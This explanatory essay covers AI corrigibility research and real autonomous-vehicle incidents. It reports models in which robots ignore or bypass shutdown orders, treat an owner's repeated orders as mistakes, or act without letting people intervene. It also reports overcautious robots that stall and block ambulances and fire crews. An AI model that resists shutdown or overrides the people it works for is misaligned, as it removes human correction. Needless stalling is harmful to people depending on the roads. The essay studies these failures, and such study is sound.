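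The robot's incentive to wait grew with its uncertainty, as expected. But the robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the true Bayesian belief, which gives the customer's indication the right weight for how noisy it is. A robot that gives the indication too little weight doesn't know which action to propose, and the customer can only accept or reject its proposal. This loss of value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

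The paper concludes that an agent that is overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. The early crossing shows how overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct. Suppose the chance that the crossing is worth −5 is 10%, but the robot puts it at 0.1%, and its owner errs 1% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 0.994 and waiting 0.989, so it trusts its own judgment over its owner's and crosses without asking. With the correct probability, acting is worth only 0.4 and waiting 0.886.

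The original game also puts no penalty on asking questions. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is genuinely uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. Under the threshold rule, such a robot will sometimes act without giving anyone a chance to stop it. This makes it incorrigible by the strict definition, but that is more a reason to loosen the definition than to build the robot that asks constantly.

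### Other ways to learn, and more than one chance

According to ZME Science, Hadfield-Menell planned to study how a robot's decisions change when it has more information about its own usefulness. A coffee robot, for example, might learn that people need it most in the morning. The original game doesn't cover this case, because in it the robot learns about *U* only from the person's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about what the human wants might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source as a condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a good model of the human. If the coffee robot could read its owner's calendar and work out when coffee is welcome, it would learn less from whether its owner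 switched it off.

Freedman and Gleave found a further problem when the game lasts more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad. But if it does nothing for the rest of the round instead of switching off, it has 99 rounds left in which to propose the good action. Because its goal is to be useful to the person, it ignores the order.

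A simple fix in this case is to let the person also answer "wait", meaning that the robot should drop this action but stay on. An order to switch off then implies that no other action is worth trying either, so the robot has no reason to ignore it. The problem is harder to fix for long plans, because people judge them less reliably than single actions, and a robot that knows this has more reason to overrule the person. Freedman and Gleave point out that the robots in their examples tend to fail mildly, usually by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

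As a robot learns more about its owner's preferences, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to the owner. Critics of the approach call this the problem of "fully updated deference". It may be harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences, but a robot wrongly convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as the owner's mistake.

### A wrong model of what people care about

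*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot infers its owner's preferences from the orders. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is how much more value it produces, on average, than a robot that follows every order.

If the robot's model is right, it can do better by using its own judgment than by obeying every order. The paper proved that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the owner is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Owners who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but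 the robot took longer to learn from their noisier orders. The same researchers think that a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

But when the robot's model left out some of the features that the owner cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could then become negative, meaning that the owner would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a delivery robot's model covers only travel time and battery use, and assumes that owners want less of both. Its owner orders a longer route to keep it away from a school at closing time. No preferences in the model could make this the best route, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often the owner repeats it. The robot may be almost certain about what its owner wants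 and still be wrong, because its model leaves out something the owner cares about.

Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still eventually reached the greatest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Their advice partly answers the question that the designer's experiment leaves open, because a designer who can't find out exactly how uncertain a robot should be can at least choose the less dangerous error.

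They also proposed a way for the robot to notice that its model of people's preferences is missing a feature. It uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the set of preferences that makes the orders it has received most probable. A robot that estimates in this way follows its first order whenever some preferences in its model could justify it. So the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks a feature, and it goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Maximum-likelihood estimates also had the advantage that the robot's actions stayed the same if it was wrong about how erratic its owner was, whereas the supposedly optimal robot's actions could change.

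Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a robot could pass this test and still not do what its owner wants. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve preferences that only the person knows. Suppose a faulty robot records a good action and a bad one under the same name, and always carries out the bad one. During the test, it sees its owner order the good action repeatedly and predicts every order correctly. After the test, it does the bad action every time, so if the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

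Carey's main example is a programming error in the robot's goal. A risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The robot knows that the two cases are equally likely and can tell from the person's orders which one it is in. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 in one case and 54 in the other, so it prefers that action whatever the person says. The error therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average value by 2.5. No game can be worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

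An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. This robot is uncertain about the person's preferences in the way the theory recommends, but it is wrong about something it was never uncertain about. As Carey explains, the earlier theorems require the robot's beliefs to be correct given the evidence, and an error in its goal or its starting assumptions breaks that condition. A robot could avoid this only if it were uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer can reason over all of that.

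In the same example, a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command scores an average of 0.9. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty. The rule works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the switch is available. Carey also considered giving the robot exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on, but even then a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch was enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the software is wrong.

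Later proposals also try to make deference independent of the robot's doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks waiting for people above the task reward, so the robot preserves its off switch even when it expects a higher reward from bypassing it. The paper also proves that a robot can always let people stop it and still do harm on balance, or do good on balance and be impossible to stop. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Thornley for agents with no preference between futures of different lengths, which would not need to be uncertain about their objectives in order to defer.

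Doubt about what people want is still useful in a robot whose software works, but many learned models don't represent it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, had a robot learn a person's tastes from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They proved that a robot with no uncertainty about those tastes, whether or not its estimate is right, never has a reason to defer to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. If communication carries a penalty, the robot has no reason to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

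In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, as the proof implies. Three robots that also estimated their own uncertainty did defer, and their decisions differed little, even though some used much rougher approximations than others. This second result is more useful to an engineer, because it shows that an approximation needing less computation can work nearly as well.

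Some doubt may be impossible to remove by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is optimal under two different goals. Seeing even a perfectly rational person take this action can't make the robot certain which goal the person has. For example, an owner who always waits for the signal may care about the law or just about safety, and the difference matters only when the road is empty and the light is red.

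### When the robot knows things that the person doesn't

All the versions of the game so far assume that the person knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal. In their example, an AI assistant has some code to delete files. The assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type, but only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations of code type and system version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

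| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user doesn't know whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the user allows it. The average payoff over both versions is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code. When the assistant asks, the user then knows that the code is new and can stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

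The assistant's independence helps the user on average, but the user can no longer stop old code on version 2.0, where that code fails. The failure is mild in this example but could be serious in others. A delivery robot is in a similar position if it can see the traffic but only its owner knows how urgent the parcel is.

If the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always wait without losing value. But a better-informed person does not always make the robot wait more, as Garber and colleagues showed with a counterexample. In a variant with three system versions, a user who could see only the first digit of the version number got the best results from an assistant that always waited, with an average value of 1. When the user could see the whole number, the best assistant waited for only one of the two types of code, and the average rose to 4/3. The extra knowledge let the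 user and assistant avoid the one really damaging combination, but only if the assistant's silence also carried information. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also reduce waiting, but if it can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always wait without losing value.

Robots can also behave differently together than alone. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the value of two robots' actions is the sum of their separate values, the pair will wait for a person whenever each robot would wait on its own. The guarantee can fail when the actions affect each other, for example if each robot blocks half of the same pavement. So an engineer who has tested each robot in a fleet separately can't assume that the whole fleet will wait.

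## What goes wrong when a robot is too sure of itself?

A fallback helps only if the robot has enough doubt to use it. A robot that is 99% confident it can make a crossing, but succeeds only 90% of the time, won't slow down, look again or ask, so nobody gets a chance to correct it. Robots can be as overconfident about the physical world as about what people want, and the way their software learns and plans makes this likely.

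### Where overconfidence comes from

A neural network can give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Consider a simple network that tells cars from cyclists by length alone. It computes a score *s* = 2(*L* − 3.25), where *L* is the length in metres, and converts it into a probability of "car" with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). A car 4.5 metres long gets 92%, while a row of traffic cones 12 metres long gets more than 99.99999%. The formula has to divide 100% between "car" and "cyclist", even when the object is neither. The result depends only on where the object's length falls relative to the 3.25-metre boundary, not on whether the training data contained anything similar. Real networks use far more features, but many end in a similar formula. Zollo and Zemel note that modern networks remain miscalibrated, especially on tasks that differ from their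 training data.

Planning can also make a robot overconfident, even when its world model is right on average. Suppose a delivery robot compares 100 routes, each with a true success rate of 80%, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The robot picks the route with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose estimate is too high. On average, that highest estimate is 92.5%. With 1,000 routes it is 96.2%, which clears the 95% threshold from the earlier examples, but the robot will still fail one time in five. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It can be worse in practice, because a model's errors tend to be largest where it has the least data, and a planner that searches widely enough will find those places. A later section covers doubt signals that counter this.

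Small errors also grow over a long prediction. If a world model adds an error of 1 cm at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, the predicted position is wrong by 16 cm after ten steps, 57 cm after 20 and nearly 12 metres after 50. Testing the model one step at a time would reveal only the 1 cm error. The risk of failure also accumulates over a series of actions. If a task needs 100 actions in a row to go right, and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. A robot that reports 99% as its confidence in the whole task is overconfident by 62 percentage points.

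### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these steps:

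| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
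| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new object with no history. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it had labelled them as a pedestrian continuously, and it never gave her that label.

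The software made this worse by treating unknown objects as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path. So when it couldn't classify the woman, it made a definite prediction that she was harmless.

The timeline lists the labels but not their probabilities, so we can't tell how confident the software was in any one of them. But a label that changes several times in about a second is good evidence of doubt, and the software didn't use that evidence. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. Steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s².

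Uber had also delayed emergency braking on purpose, because its engineers worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. In that time it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

In Tempe the delay started 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 19 metres during it. The software then sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

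The delay was meant to keep the car from being too cautious, and it could have been reasonable if the operator had been reliable. In the threshold rule's terms, Uber relied on a high *q*, the chance that the person's decision leads to success. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that long lapses of attention are typical of people who supervise automation. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

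When the one-second delay began, avoiding the woman already required harder braking than the software allowed, mainly because the software had predicted her path wrongly for more than four seconds. The delay was therefore only part of the cause, but together with the ban on braking to soften a collision, it left the car almost unable to respond on its own. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake as hard as it was allowed to even when braking could only reduce the impact.

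### Making way for school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used a different remedy for timidity, a feature to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

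The feature had been in the cars earlier without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous only when it began receiving new predictions. An engineer who checked the feature and the predictions separately could therefore have missed the problem. The fix may also have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry that covers this update and involves nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

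### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

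The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car came up behind police who were holding back freeway traffic in San Francisco. It tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

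On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (quoted in CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. It had no software fix yet for the closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways for the time being.

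It is tempting to call all this overconfidence, but the public documents don't settle the matter. In the filing on the spring events, Waymo wrote that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, and it is blank. At least three faults would fit:

- The software could represent a closed lane but gave it too low a probability. This would be overconfidence.
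- The software had no concept that covered the arrangement of cones and signs in front of it. Its probabilities might have been sensible for everything it could represent, like those of the robot with no variable for hedges.
- The software recognised the closure but ranked another hazard as worse. In that case its losses were wrong, and better calibration would not have helped.

The police incident is ambiguous in the same way. Software that has no category for a rolling roadblock might detect only slow vehicles and an empty shoulder.

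The spring remedy addressed several of these possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in such a zone, so a car can respond before it is sure. The later incidents show that these changes were not enough, but we can't tell from them which changes fell short.

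Two other recalls in 2026 help to distinguish a car's doubt from how it acts on that doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. These cars had detected the danger, so the fault was that their fallback was too weak. The second November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something briefly hid the officer. As in Tempe, a change in sensor readings may have erased information the software already had, but Waymo didn't explain in its public statement how the software handled the gap.

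Waymo's fleet has a good overall record despite these failures. Rivers reports Waymo's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. But a fleet that is safer than human drivers on average can still be dangerous in a rare situation that its software handles badly, and its crash rate may not show this. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so those incidents add nothing to its crash figures, even though a car at freeway speed among road workers could kill several people.

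### How well calibrated are current robots?

None of these accident and recall documents includes the car's own estimate of the probability that it was wrong. In simulation, researchers can record this estimate on every attempt. Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They used LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated household tasks such as putting soup tins in a basket. They tested 22 combinations of model and task set, including compressed versions of one model. They measured each robot's confidence before its first movement, when a warning would be most useful. The table shows two task sets for each model.

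| Model | Task set | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA | 10 (long tasks) | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| MolmoAct | 10 (long tasks) | 77.2% | 0.175 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| UniVLA | 10 (long tasks) | 93.2% | 0.134 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 |

The largest error in the study is OpenVLA's 38-point gap between confidence and success on the long tasks, where the robot failed almost half the time. On the Object tasks it succeeded 88% of the time, and its average confidence must have been within 6 points of that. If its confidence stayed near 90% on the long tasks, that would explain the gap.

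But some of the other errors come from underconfidence. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial tasks, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can explain at most 2.8 of its 16.2 points of error. At least 13.4 points must come from underconfidence. A robot like this would ask for help far too often if its engineers used its confidence without correcting it.

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on tasks they were good at, but UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest this may be because OpenVLA and MolmoAct assign a probability directly to each part of a movement. UniVLA and NORA instead choose compressed codes that a decoder turns into movements, and a code's probability may be less closely related to success.

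Waiting before judging its own confidence can help a robot. In the settings that Zollo and Zemel tracked over time, the calibration of the robot's current confidence improved sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse again. They suggest that a robot about to pick up a wine glass could first hover above the stem, then judge whether it is confident enough to go on.

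They also tested two remedies that leave the robot's movements unchanged. The first averages the robot's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". This cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal tasks, but made little difference to the other three models. Averaging can help because wording affects these networks more than it should. On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA's first arm movement stayed exactly the same after only about 10% of rewordings.

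The second remedy is a form of *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve to past outcomes and uses it to correct the model's confidence. OpenVLA's movements have seven parts, including gripper opening and wrist rotation, and the calibration error was up to twice as large for some parts as for others. Fitting a separate curve to each part lowered the error by almost 20% in some cases. These results all come from simulation, on tasks similar to the models' training tasks, so the errors could be larger in a real kitchen.

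Another, more basic problem with reading a robot's confidence from its next movement is that the robot may be very unsure about a choice that has no effect on the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may be unsure whether to open or close its empty gripper because it learned from people who did both at random while moving it.

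Their remedy is to learn the probability of eventual success from complete attempts with known outcomes. Training moves each step's estimate towards the next step's, and the last estimate towards the actual result. In every setting they tested, including four vision-language-action models and recordings from a real robot arm, this gave a lower Brier score over the course of an attempt than training each estimate directly on the final result. The movement probabilities also became useful again, giving competitive estimates once trained this way. When OpenVLA used the estimates to choose among several possible movements, its success rate in simulation rose by 15%.

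In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tried to correct the movement probabilities themselves. On 100 held-out attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA's original confidence predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.4485. With so few attempts, this is no different from chance, so the confidence was useless for predicting failure. Godwin then paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by the fraction of the attempt that had passed, and trained the network to be at least 20 points more confident in the successful one. If its confidence was 90% in the success and 85% in the failure, the penalty was (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. The penalty fell to zero once the gap reached 20 points.

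The AUROC rose to 0.7327, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. The same probabilities express the robot's confidence and select its movements, so training one can disturb the other. Godwin compared retraining with a small add-on that reads the network's internal signals without changing its movements. The add-on's AUROC was 0.6436, but the difference was too uncertain to show that retraining was better. An engineer who cares about the success rate might well prefer the add-on, a kind of failure detector that a later section covers. Godwin's method also improves only discrimination, so its output would still need calibration before anyone could compare it with a threshold.

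Many newer models can't be measured this way because, as Huang and colleagues point out, they generate smooth, continuous movements and give no probability for each one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates for such models by checking whether tasks with more uncertainty have lower success rates. The paper calls this a measure of calibration, but like the risk-coverage curve, the test depends only on how the uncertainty estimates are ranked, so a badly overconfident robot could still get a perfect score.

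## What goes wrong when a robot is too timid?

A robot that stops too readily can also do harm, often to people who aren't using it. A car that braked at every hint of danger might have avoided hitting the woman in Tempe, but in San Francisco in December 2025 a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. But a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice rather than taking control. The car typically then drives on.

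According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and some stood in junctions while they waited. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a public hearing in March 2026 that the cars had few problems early on and that requests overloaded the system in the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo was still serving the city at 4 p.m., but at 5:46 the mayor texted its co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and at 6 p.m. the company paused the service (Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026)).

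City officials at the hearing cited Waymo data listing 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each in the affected area (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Just over 800 of the company's cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two long stops per car. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA) is probably a count of stops rather than cars. Some of the stops may have been ordinary gridlock that also held up human drivers.

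The effect on emergency services is clearer. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Besides delaying the ambulance, cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo manager who admitted at the hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard."

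Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. The threshold for asking might have been sensible on an ordinary day, when answers came quickly. During the blackout, answers took longer and a stopped car did more harm, so according to the queue calculation in an earlier section, the cars should have asked less often.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He thought the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had been free to proceed without a person's approval. The 7,000 crossings give Riggs's view some support, but Waymo didn't disclose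 how many a person had approved.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to tell its cars about power cuts. Jain said a car that knows about a regional outage doesn't need to contact an assistant at a dark light. Waymo didn't explain what the cars had been unsure of, but a simple example shows how such information could help. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 500 is dark, and that a car's cameras miss a working light one time in 1,000. About one in three signals that look dark to the car are then working, so it has good reason to ask before it crosses. If the car learns that nine in ten signals in the district are dark, the chance that this one is working falls to about one in 9,000, and the car can cross without asking even though its threshold for asking hasn't changed.

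### When many robots doubt at once

Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose that each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it only about 0.01% of the time, so 70 assistants seem far more than enough. But if a blackout raises that 1% to 20%, about 160 cars need help at once. That is more than twice the number of assistants available, even if all 70 are on duty and none has to help cars in other cities.

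The cars run the same software and met the same unusual situation, so they tended to request help at the same time. Testing one car alone wouldn't reveal this. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. More staff would help only if the cars could still reach them. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a power cut could also take down wireless communications, and that a car might reject every action the remote assistant recommends.

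Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking each other. If car A blocks car B and B blocks C, answering C's request is useless until A and B have moved. A help desk that answers requests in order of arrival may therefore start with cars that are still blocked.

Waymo's cars got in the way again in 2026, though not always because they were unsure. On 4 July dozens of them stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and crews towed several that had run out of charge (Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Waymo blamed the congestion, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, and neither account shows that the cars were too cautious. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked a street that emergency crews were trying to use during a mass shooting. A CNN investigation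 found that robotaxis were still disrupting emergency work in June (Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to GSMinfo's summary, bus drivers in San Francisco had logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and Cummings estimated that each delay took about 20 minutes to resolve. Police officers in Austin had learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support. The records cover many kinds of fault, so they show how much work a stuck robot creates for a city but not how often timidity was the cause.

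### Why robots freeze in crowds

A passenger whose car got stuck during the blackout told The Drive that many people were crossing the street because the lights were out, and guessed that the car "just didn't know what to do". That was a guess, but crowds have long been a problem for robots.

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy hall and predicts each pedestrian's path separately. Its estimate of each person's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. With 95% confidence, it can predict a person's position to within about 0.6 metres either way one second ahead, but only to within 3 metres five seconds ahead. With several people in the hall, these margins soon cover the whole floor, and the robot finds no path it considers safe. It then stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

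Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* that uncertainty about each person's path has little to do with why a robot freezes in a crowd, so better predictions alone may not help. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the example of people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot knew exactly where each of them was heading, it would see no gap, because it would expect them to keep walking as if it weren't there. Real people usually make room. Trautman grants that more precise predictions can be enough in a sparse crowd.

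A robot that freezes in this way is underconfident because its model doesn't account for people making room for it. Because it freezes, it also never finds out that they would have done so, a problem discussed in a later section.

Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's own. The software first predicts each path separately. It then adjusts the probability of each combination of paths, multiplying it by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

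$$1 - \alpha e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* controls the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α close to 1, the factor is near 0 if the two would be in the same place and near 1 if they would be far apart.

For example, suppose a person coming towards the robot would go straight 70% of the time and drift to one side 30% of the time if the robot weren't there. If the robot also goes straight, the model multiplies the 0.7 by 0.05, because the two would meet head-on, and the 0.3 by 0.98, because the person would move aside. The resulting weights are 0.035 and 0.294, which give the person an 89% chance of moving aside, so the robot finds a way through. It takes one step along the most likely combination of paths and then recalculates, in case the person is looking at a phone and doesn't move.

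### The cafeteria experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a wheeled robot completed 488 runs of 6 metres through crowds of five to thirty people. The diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave the robot a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the robot considered only the five people it was most likely to hit.

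A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. In that case, an operator following the robot stopped it. The table compares a planner that predicted each person's path separately with two that predicted everyone's paths together. The last column shows the results recalculated from the paper's counts as if all three planners had met the same mix of crowds.

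| How the robot predicted people | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Together, with one goal per person | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Together, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The paper reports that the planner with separate predictions was unsafe more than three times as often as the best of the other planners, but it also met denser crowds on average. After adjustment for crowd density, it was still unsafe about twice as often. The adjusted figures are rough, since some levels of crowding had only a few runs, and the operator's presence may have influenced the crowd.

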